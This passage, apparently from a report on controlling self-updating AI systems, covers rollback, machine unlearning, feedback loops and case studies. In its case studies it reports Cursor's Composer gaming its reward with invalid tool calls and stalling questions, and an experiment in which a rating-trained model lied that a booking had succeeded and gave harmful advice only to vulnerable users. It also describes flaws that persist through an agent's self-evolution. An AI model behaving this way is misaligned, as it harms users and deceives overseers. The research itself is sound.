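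There is some evidence that traits can spread, though not that hidden goals can. For a period, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, which Redwood Research attributes to a stray character trait that spread during deployment. Liu and colleagues let agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours, and some rewrote the file containing their core instructions. The researchers gave one of the rewritten files to four models and tried 30 attacks that used hidden instructions. All four models became somewhat harder to fool, probably because many popular posts on Moltbook were about security. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) instead found that personal agents became less robust to such attacks as they evolved.

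Redwood Research considered a coordinated spread of dangerous goals still quite unlikely with the models it discussed, because those models were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning, but it expected these limitations to disappear soon. Of the company safety reports it examined, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed the risk. Redwood recommends that companies stop assuming a model's motivations at release will last throughout deployment, and audit models continually while they are in use.

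## Undoing what a system has learned

An audit that finds a bad trait in a deployed model helps only if someone can remove the trait. On this definition, people control a learning system if they can reverse any update within a set time and at a set cost. The clinic already requires part of this, since the duty nurse must be able to restore the previous version within 15 minutes.

"Reverse" can mean two things. Suppose the assistant trained one night on a batch of corrections that removed the advice to call an ambulance, and 40 nights of useful learning followed. The clinic might want to restore the version from before that night, which is called rollback. Or it might want the version it would have now if the assistant had never trained on those corrections, which is what machine unlearning aims to produce.

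Rolling a model back, subtracting a bad update, and never having trained on the bad data can give three different results. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each night's training moves it halfway to the value that best fits that night's data. On the first night the data are bad and the best fit is 1, so the weight moves to 0.5. On the second night the data are fine and the best fit is 0.8, so the weight moves to 0.65. Rolling back to before the bad night gives 0, and subtracting the bad night's change gives 0.15. Without the bad night, the weight would be 0.4. Subtraction gives the wrong value because the size of the second change depended on where the first had left the weight.

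### Four operations

An operator can undo an update in one of four ways, depending on where the system stored it. If the update is stored in an adapter, such as a LoRA, the operator can remove the adapter, but this works only until the vendor merges it into the main weights and keeps training.

| Operation | What it restores | What it loses or leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a checkpoint | The exact earlier weights | Loses everything learned since, good or bad |
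| Delete a stored memory | The store without that entry | Leaves anything the system derived from the entry, such as summaries or weights trained on it |
| Remove an adapter | The exact model underneath | Loses everything else in the adapter, and breaks later add-ons trained on top of it |
| Unlearn from merged weights | Ideally, the model that would exist without the data | Often leaves traces, and may damage other abilities |

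Rollback is the most dependable of the four, and companies use it. OpenAI did so in 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. Storing the checkpoints is also cheap for a model of modest size. A checkpoint of 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes 16 gigabytes, so a year of nightly checkpoints would fit on one 6-terabyte disk, and a vendor saves very little by keeping only two weeks of them.

The vendor also has to save the memory, tools and instructions that went with each checkpoint. Otherwise, restoring the March checkpoint will combine March's weights with May's notes, a system that nobody has tested. The restored version may also be out of date. If a drug warning about mild rashes came out in April, the March assistant will treat a mild rash as routine again.

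### Exact unlearning and sharded retraining

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give the strictest definition of unlearning. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the data, $Z$ the part to remove and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

$$U(A(D), D, Z) \quad \text{has the same distribution as} \quad A(D \setminus Z)$$

The definition of exact unlearning compares distributions because training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two models can have different weights even if they learned from the same data. Exact unlearning doesn't guarantee that a fact is removed from the model, since the remaining data may contain it too.

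Retraining from scratch without $Z$ meets the definition but takes the most computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated). The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by a vote. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also divides each shard into slices and saves a checkpoint before training on each new slice, so that retraining can start from the last checkpoint saved before the example was used. According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), sharding works with any kind of machine-learning model, while slicing requires one that trains incrementally.

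Suppose the vendor has 100,000 corrections from all its customers and divides them into 20 shards of 5,000. One request for removal means retraining on about 5,000 examples instead of 100,000. Slicing saves at most another third on average. If the vendor saves up $K$ requests and handles them together, the expected number of examples, with $N$ for the size of the dataset and $S$ for the number of shards, is

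$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right) - K$$

For 20 requests this is about 64,000. For 60 it is about 95,000, because by then nearly every shard contains something to remove. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the savings disappeared above about three requests per shard.

Splitting the data can also make the models less accurate. With 20 shards and 50 slices, retraining on a set of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as starting from scratch, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the drop in accuracy considerably. This is closer to the clinic's case, where the vendor fine-tunes an existing language model, but it can't undo what that model learned from its original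 training data.

The clinic's nightly checkpoints already work like slices. To remove the March corrections, the vendor could restore the checkpoint from the day before and rerun the next 40 nights of training without them. If each night's training takes an hour, this takes 40 hours, so the nurse would switch to an older version at once and the vendor would install the repaired version two days later. The vendor would need to keep every night's corrections as well as the checkpoints.

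Even a perfect replay would not quite produce the assistant that the clinic would have had without the fault, because staff wrote April's corrections in response to the faulty version's replies and would otherwise have written different ones. Deletion requests can also depend on the model, as when patients ask the vendor to remove their data because they saw the assistant repeat it. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the guarantee for sharding holds when requests do not depend on the published model, but its guarantees for requests that do depend on the model require the shards to be chosen independently of one another.

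Such requests also conflict with rollback. If a patient has a right to have her messages removed, the vendor can't keep using checkpoints trained on them, so the long archive that makes rollback easy also leaves the vendor with more checkpoints to clean up.

### Approximate unlearning

Most methods for large models settle for a result close to retraining. In the usual formal version, which comes from research on privacy, every set $M$ of possible models must satisfy

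$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in M] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in M] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. For instance, $M$ could be all the models that reveal a certain patient's phone number. If a retrained model would do so with probability 1%, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ zero, an unlearned model may do so with probability at most 1.1%. The term $\delta$ allows a small extra probability on top of this.

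Some methods come with a proof that they meet such a bound. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), for example, starts by loading an earlier checkpoint, so it combines rollback with unlearning. But most of the proofs require simple loss functions that neural networks don't have, and the few exceptions have other conditions. Other methods are heuristics, such as training the model to do badly on the unwanted data or training it further on everything else.

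In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested both kinds. In each run, they added a random half of a set of candidate batches to the training data, trained a model, and then had it unlearn those batches. An auditor then guessed from the final model which batches had been in the data. If the guesses beat chance, the unlearning left traces. The researchers converted the auditor's score into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

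Methods with proofs, including *Rewind-to-Delete*, had very small lower bounds, which are consistent with their guarantees but don't confirm them. For the heuristics, the bound was often above 50 or 60. Since $e^{50}$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, a guarantee that weak would rule out almost nothing. The auditor had advantages an outsider would lack, such as knowing the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The experiments used small image and text datasets, so they don't measure how much a large language model would reveal.

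### Forgotten material that returns

Unlearning may not last in a system that keeps learning, because further training can bring back what the model seemed to have forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage, although the new data did not contain it. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that models regained some biosecurity knowledge after training on harmless general-purpose text.

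Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause using a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They first made a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights forget ten of the authors. They then trained some versions on other facts about those ten, such as where they were born, and others on the names of different authors, using questions worded like the forgotten ones. Training on different authors' names consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. With one unlearning method, it restored them after a few steps, while training on other facts about the forgotten authors restored none.

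*BLUR* had reached a different conclusion, that relearning is stronger when the new data overlap more with the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues reply that its datasets differed in size, so some models trained for more steps. When they gave every model the same number of steps and took the highest recovery at any point, most of the difference disappeared. In one test, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. (Taking the highest point measures the worst case, so typical recovery would be lower.)

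If sentence form is the main cause, the clinic has reason to worry, because its assistant trains every night on replies that all look alike. If the vendor makes it unlearn a patient's address, a few weeks of corrections to other patients' appointment letters might bring the address back. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the unwanted data in many ways before unlearning it made recovery much weaker.

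Further unlearning, like further training, can partly restore what a model had forgotten. *CATA* (2026) made an image classifier forget several classes one after another, and the classifier's accuracy on the earlier classes partly recovered as it processed later requests.

Exact unlearning would prevent this. If the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, they will still share one after identical further training, and an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee also carries over. This suggests testing unlearning fairly by giving the unlearned model and a retrained one the same new data and then comparing them, as *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does for models of networks of facts. The vendor could try this with an invented fact, such as the name of a clinic cat. It would train one copy of the assistant on the fact and then make that copy unlearn it, keep a second copy that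 never saw the fact, and give both the next month's corrections. If only the first copy can then give the cat's name, the unlearning failed.

### Influence that outlives its source

Even when a bad change sits in readable instructions or tools, further learning from good data may not remove it.

A compiler turns source code into software that can run. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a rigged compiler that put its hidden flaw back in whenever it compiled a new version of itself, even if the source code was clean. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether AI coding agents that rewrite themselves can pass on flaws in a similar way. They used three agents from published research, all with fixed weights. Each improved itself on a contaminated benchmark and acquired an instruction or tool that made it omit a standard security check from the programs it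 wrote, though one did so only after the researchers had changed its internal prompt.

Roesner and Kohno then replaced the contaminated benchmark with a clean one and let the agents keep evolving. The flaw remained in all three agents. In tests on ordinary tasks, 28 to 30 of every 30 programs still lacked the check. A clean benchmark does not penalize such a flaw, because a program without the check works just as well. A general security benchmark did no better, even with an added task about this check. That task's wording often didn't trigger the bad instruction, so the agents could pass without losing it.

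Only a benchmark designed to penalise this flaw reduced the number of insecure programs, to 8 in 30 for one agent and to zero for the other two. One of those two deleted the instruction, and the other kept it in a milder, conditional form. To build the benchmark, the researchers had to know what the flaw was and what triggered it. The persistence tests followed one contaminated version of each agent, so they show that a flaw can survive clean evolution but not how often it would.

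Restoring the original agents would have removed the flaw immediately, along with everything else the agents had learned. A less drastic rollback requires knowing which version first had the flaw and which later versions descend from it. A developer therefore needs to record each version's parent, the data and memories that went into the version, and the update rule that produced it.

Suppose the clinic's vendor serves 30 clinics and in March merges one clinic's adapter into the model they all share. After 40 nightly updates at each clinic, 1,200 versions may have inherited a fault from that adapter. If the vendor has recorded which earlier versions each one was built from, it can list them in seconds. Otherwise, it has to test each one for a fault that its tests have already missed once. The records should also show which models trained on another model's outputs, since a fault can spread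 that way without shared weights.

Research on repair is at an early stage. Pu and colleagues cite a survey that found little evidence on repairing a fault across successive versions, or on whether a repaired system can safely start learning again. They also point out that a system that can revise its own rollback procedure could make later changes harder to correct, so the rollback procedure and the records need the same protection from updates as an update gate.

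### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as the data used to train them. The reasoning, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, is that a model is partly a product of its data, so deleting only the data leaves the data's influence in place.

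The law firm Mintz (2024) traces algorithm deletion orders to the 2019 Cambridge Analytica case, which concerned data collected illegally from Facebook users. The order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. In January 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete, within 90 days, all models it had developed with improperly obtained photos. A year later the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote the FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, who said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and noted that earlier offenders had kept their algorithms. In 2022 the FTC ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms because its app Kurbo had allegedly collected children's data without their parents' consent, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms*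 (2022).

These orders require proof only that a model was trained on the photos, not that it still reveals anything about them. Applied literally to a system that learns every night, such an order would cover every version from the first one trained on improper data onward. The clinic's vendor could keep its earlier checkpoints if it had any and could prove when the data came in. A vendor that had kept only the latest version would have no model left.

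The FTC has recently been more reluctant to use this remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to another company in violation of its own privacy policy. The announced terms prohibit OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but do not require anyone to delete data or models. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that on the same day Commissioner Mark Meador called such deletions among "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained on the table. In June, however, the agency ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach, according to *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026).

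Clarifai, which had obtained the OkCupid photos in 2014 to train facial-recognition models, deleted them anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC in April and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The company did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

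### Effects outside the system

Deleting Clarifai's models did not undo anything they had done in those years. The definition has the same gap even when reversal works perfectly, because it covers the system's state but not what the system has already done.

Suppose ten patients a week write to the clinic about chest pain, and staff notice the missing ambulance advice after six weeks. The nurse restores a good version in 15 minutes, which meets the clinic's target, but by then about 60 people have received a dangerous reply. The clinic can contact them only if it kept a log of which version wrote each message. Some of them may also have concluded from the replies that chest pain isn't urgent, and restoring the assistant won't change their minds.

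Checking a system's work beforehand is more useful than rollback when its actions can't be undone. A definition of "controllable" that covers such actions would therefore require limits on how much a new version can do before someone has checked its results. The clinic could let each night's version answer only a tenth of the messages on its first day, or hold back replies about certain symptoms until a nurse has read them.

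Effects outside the system can also influence it after it is restored. If the assistant writes a summary of each conversation into the patient's record, six weeks of summaries will describe chest pain as a minor complaint. The restored assistant may read them the next time one of these patients writes, and the vendor may train on them. The clinic would have to find and correct those summaries before it switched the nightly learning back on.

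## Feedback loops: systems that shape the people and data they learn from

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs alter the data it later learns from. The summaries that a faulty assistant leaves in patients' records are part of such a loop. Patients' behavior can also be part of one. If the assistant keeps telling people that chest pain is probably minor, some will stop mentioning it, and it will come up less often in the next month's messages. The assistant will then fit its data very well, so a monitor that compares its predictions with that data will detect no problem.

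This suggests another definition, under which people control a learning system if its effects on the people and data it learns from stay within agreed limits. The EU's duty on feedback loops has a similar aim but sets no limits. To set a limit, the clinic would have to know how strong the loop is and which of its effects matter.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads people take.

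Machine learning usually assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution that appears once a model with weights $\theta$ is in use. Retraining then means finding the weights that do best on the data that the previous weights produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example $Z$. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model, so that it is already the best fit to the data it causes.

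Suppose a video app predicts how many minutes a day its average user will watch, and queues up videos to fill that time. With no queue people would watch for 10 minutes, and each predicted minute adds half a minute. Every week the company resets the prediction to the latest average:

$$\theta(t+1) = 10 + 0.5\,\theta(t)$$

If the first prediction is 10 minutes, the next are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. The error in the average is 5 minutes in the first week and 2.5 in the second, and eventually disappears. By then the model is stable, and people watch for twice as long as they would have without it.

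A monitor that tracked the error would have shown steady improvement. If the company had frozen the model's prediction at 10 minutes, the error would have stayed at 5 minutes, but people would have watched for only 15. Drift detectors would flag the rising numbers without showing that the app had caused them, although *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect drift caused by a model's own predictions.

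With 1.1 in place of 0.5, the predictions don't settle. They go from 10 to 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and keep growing until something outside the equation, such as the length of the day, stops them.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The three quantities describe the people and the loss:

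- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the weights move by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one into the other.
- $\beta$, the smoothness, limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the weights or the data change.
- $\gamma$, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss. The larger it is, the more steeply the loss rises on either side of its lowest point.

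If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the gradient by at most $\beta\varepsilon$. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the retrained models differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. When this bound is below 1, every round of retraining brings the models closer together. For the video app, with half the squared error as the loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so the loop converges when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and the theorem gives no guarantee when it is 1.1.

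A company could estimate the sensitivity by showing random groups of users slightly different predictions. If raising the predicted watch time by two minutes makes people watch for one minute more, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.5. But a week-long test would miss habits that take a year to form. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whereas people remember what earlier versions showed them.

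Retraining may never settle if any of the three conditions on the data and the loss fails. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A route-planning app could do the same if it predicted that a road would be clear and sent everyone down it, then predicted a jam and sent everyone elsewhere. The loss of a large neural network generally has no minimum curvature, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the clinic's assistant will settle.

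A stable model is also not necessarily the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues compare it with the performative optimum, the model with the lowest loss on the data that results from its own deployment. In a version of their biased-coin example, a coin has a 70% chance of heads if the model predicts even odds, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises that chance by 0.2 points. Retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, which matches the true chance. The performative optimum predicts 83% and pushes the true chance to 77%, but its squared error is slightly lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A model can therefore gain accuracy by influencing the outcome more.

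*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even converge to the point with the highest loss. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys newer methods that reach stable points faster or under more uncertainty, and warns that some may favour models whose data vary less, which could increase bias. Convergence is therefore worth having, since a loop that diverges is out of control, but it is little evidence that the result is desirable.

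### Recommenders in simulation

Most research on loops that run through people concerns recommender systems.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a user's interest in each item as a number $\mu_t$ that changes with exposure. For example, clicking on an item might raise the user's interest in it a little, and ignoring it might lower it. They call the loop weakly degenerate if interest strays arbitrarily far from where it began, even if it sometimes returns, and strongly degenerate if it moves away for good:

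$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty$$

Under mild conditions, this happens to any item that the user sees often enough, whatever the recommender does. The recommender mainly affects the speed. In simulations, degeneration was fastest when the system knew the user's interests exactly, slower when it had to learn them, and slowest when it recommended items at random. Better predictions made the problem worse because the system kept choosing the items the user was most likely to click on.

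Adding random exploration does not reliably help, because it can lead the system to the items that reinforce themselves most strongly. Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so that the system can limit how often anyone sees the same one. But if the items are categories such as "political videos", adding new videos doesn't create new categories.

A loop can also change what people do without changing what they like. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences who were more likely to choose items near the top of a list. When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. When the recommenders retrained at every step on data shaped by their own recommendations, all but the random one made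 users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and this excess similarity kept growing without making users better off. The users who benefited least had generally become the most like their nearest neighbours.

This comparison separates the effect of repeated learning from the effect of having a recommender at all. But the result depends on the model. In a simulation of online shopping, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that some recommenders made customers more alike, while others made them slightly more different. Purchases still became concentrated on products that were already popular.

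Chaney and colleagues recommend that platforms at least record which recommendations people saw along with what they chose. In a preliminary test, weighting observations to correct for the recommender's influence made users better off and less alike. The clinic's vendor could similarly record which version of the assistant a patient had been talking to before each message.

### When changing the audience improves the score

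Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict, for example by driving away the least predictable users. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the predicted crash.

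Whether a system exploits this second route depends on how it learns. Krueger and colleagues built a game in which one action gains half a point now but loses a whole point at the next step. A program trained only on immediate reward should always take the half point, and ordinary training produced programs that did. They then added an outer loop that trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, the programs often gave up the half point for the later gain, even though the reward was the same.

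In a simulated news site, the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so a test of a weak model might miss it.

A company adds a similar outer loop when it trains several versions and keeps whichever has the best figures after a month. Each version may learn only from immediate clicks, but the selection favours any version that has made its users easier to please. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by rotating the programs among different environments, so that none would benefit from its own influence. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

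Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose limits on the change in people. They first train a model on past clicks to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare the prediction with "safe shifts", changes that they are willing to trust. One choice is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur if the user saw random items, which they call the natural preference shift. The measured distance is

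$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chose, $u_t$ the user's preferences under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences under the safe shift. It is large when people enjoy things that they wouldn't have enjoyed otherwise. This is a kind of drift bound that applies to people instead of to the model.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences adapted to what they expected to see. The table shows how much the chosen items were worth to these users by three standards:

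| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with safe-shift penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best on engagement, which is normally the only thing a platform measures, but its users would have found the same items worthless under their original preferences. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a large enough drop for a company to notice.

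These figures assume perfect knowledge of how the users' preferences change. When the researchers used their trained prediction model both to build and to judge an unpenalised long-term recommender, they estimated its total score on the three standards at 7.17, but the true value was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the penalised system well above it, but a harmful system could have passed a fixed safety threshold based on such estimates. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that real users' preferences change in more complicated ways.

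### Audits and experiments on real platforms

Simulations assume that recommendations affect what people do or want, so they can show how a loop might behave but not how strong it is. Field studies observe real people, but *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platforms restrict these studies and that they rarely last long.

Many audits of recommender systems have found less steering toward radical content than critics expected. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports on one audit, whose co-author Manoel Ribeiro concluded that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people typically choose. Such audits measure what a system recommends, but not how the recommendations affect people's opinions.

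In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether video recommendations change people's political opinions. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Some received mostly recommendations from the same side as the video they had just watched, and others received an even mix. The recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers do not rule out effects from years of use or on a small, vulnerable group.

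In a longer study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one also had no detectable effect on political attitudes. But removing a recommender may not undo its earlier effects, and an experiment on X suggests that it doesn't.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who already used the algorithm,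 switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after it was turned off. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default. Still, the result weakens the inference from the Facebook and Instagram study that the algorithm had never had an effect. It is also a case in which restoring a system's earlier state leaves its users changed.

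Most of these experiments test only one part of the loop, how recommendations affect people. Both groups share a platform whose model continues to train on all its users, so comparing them misses any effect that reaches both equally. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the related point that the Facebook and Instagram study could not measure how ranking algorithms change what people choose to post.

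Feedback loops can also improve a system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a live recommender in which an intervention supplied new, informative data that let the system correct inaccurate estimates of what its users liked.

Together, the field studies suggest that mass radicalisation within weeks is unlikely, and show that a feed can sometimes cause small but lasting changes in opinion. They do not measure what happens when a model and its users adapt to each other for years.

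### Cursor's Composer

Language models have begun to learn from their users in the same way. Cursor's coding model, Composer, is the best-documented case of a loop that repeats often. In each cycle, according to Jackson and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. Each update must pass tests that include the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.

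The five-hour cycle keeps nearly all the training data relevant to the version in use. With older data, the model would learn from the behaviour of a version that no longer exists. The researchers say this would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The company ran A/B tests, giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. The assistant's code survived in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that the model trains on, so they are better evidence that training worked as designed than that users were better off.

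Composer twice found a way to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. It has to issue a correctly formatted tool call to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success scored 1 point and a failure scored −1, a task with a 30% chance of success would score −0.4 on average, while a discarded example would score 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

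In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. This was harder to recognise because clarifying questions are often useful. The reward never made asking another question worse than editing, so without a change the share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

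A test suite could easily miss both problems. A model may solve a clearly worded test task and still avoid similar tasks when a real user might react badly. Cursor therefore needed to monitor the model's behavior in use as well as test it before release.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can't cheat as easily when real people judge the results, and that each attempt becomes a bug report. This is plausible for faults users can see. A programmer notices at once that an edit never arrived, but may not notice for months that the new code has a security hole, and until then the feedback loop rewards the insecure code.

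### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users' reactions had shaped the update, although it was an ordinary release by a developer rather than automatic learning.

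OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

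Results from OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company decided to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

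The A/B tests were unlikely to expose the fault. They relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well. An independent check has to measure something that the training does not reward.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore fully deployed for about three days before the rollback began and for part of a fourth day during it. A company releasing at Composer's fastest pace would put out 19 newer versions in four days, each trained partly on the reactions of people who had used a faulty one.

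Since then, OpenAI has said that it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. These changes should catch this fault if it recurs. They help less with faults that nobody has thought to test for, because the company would again depend on its testers' impressions to find them.

### Manipulation learned from users' ratings

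Models trained on user ratings can learn worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Some of these simulated users rewarded harmful answers. Although the assistant began with its normal safety training, it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

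In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error but could not see the tool's output, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist and learned to encourage violence or drug use in users who wanted encouragement.

When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions, gave them harmful advice, and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with these vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

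Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about the result and learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

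The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers admit that one setting was unrealistic. They also found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion weights, but all these models are small by the standards of late 2026. The result shows that a feedback loop can teach a model to give bad advice when a few people reward it, but not how often this happens in real products. For a clinic, the targeting is the most worrying part. If its assistant learned from patients' ratings, a few very anxious patients might consistently reward false reassurance, and the assistant could learn to give it to them while average satisfaction and safety scores stayed high.

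### What to hold steady

Limiting a feedback loop requires choosing which quantity to limit. Model error is the easiest choice because engineers already measure it and a rise in error often signals real trouble. But error can stay low while a system changes people's behavior. The video app's average prediction had no error after the app doubled how long people watched. An error limit can even reward influence, as in the coin example.

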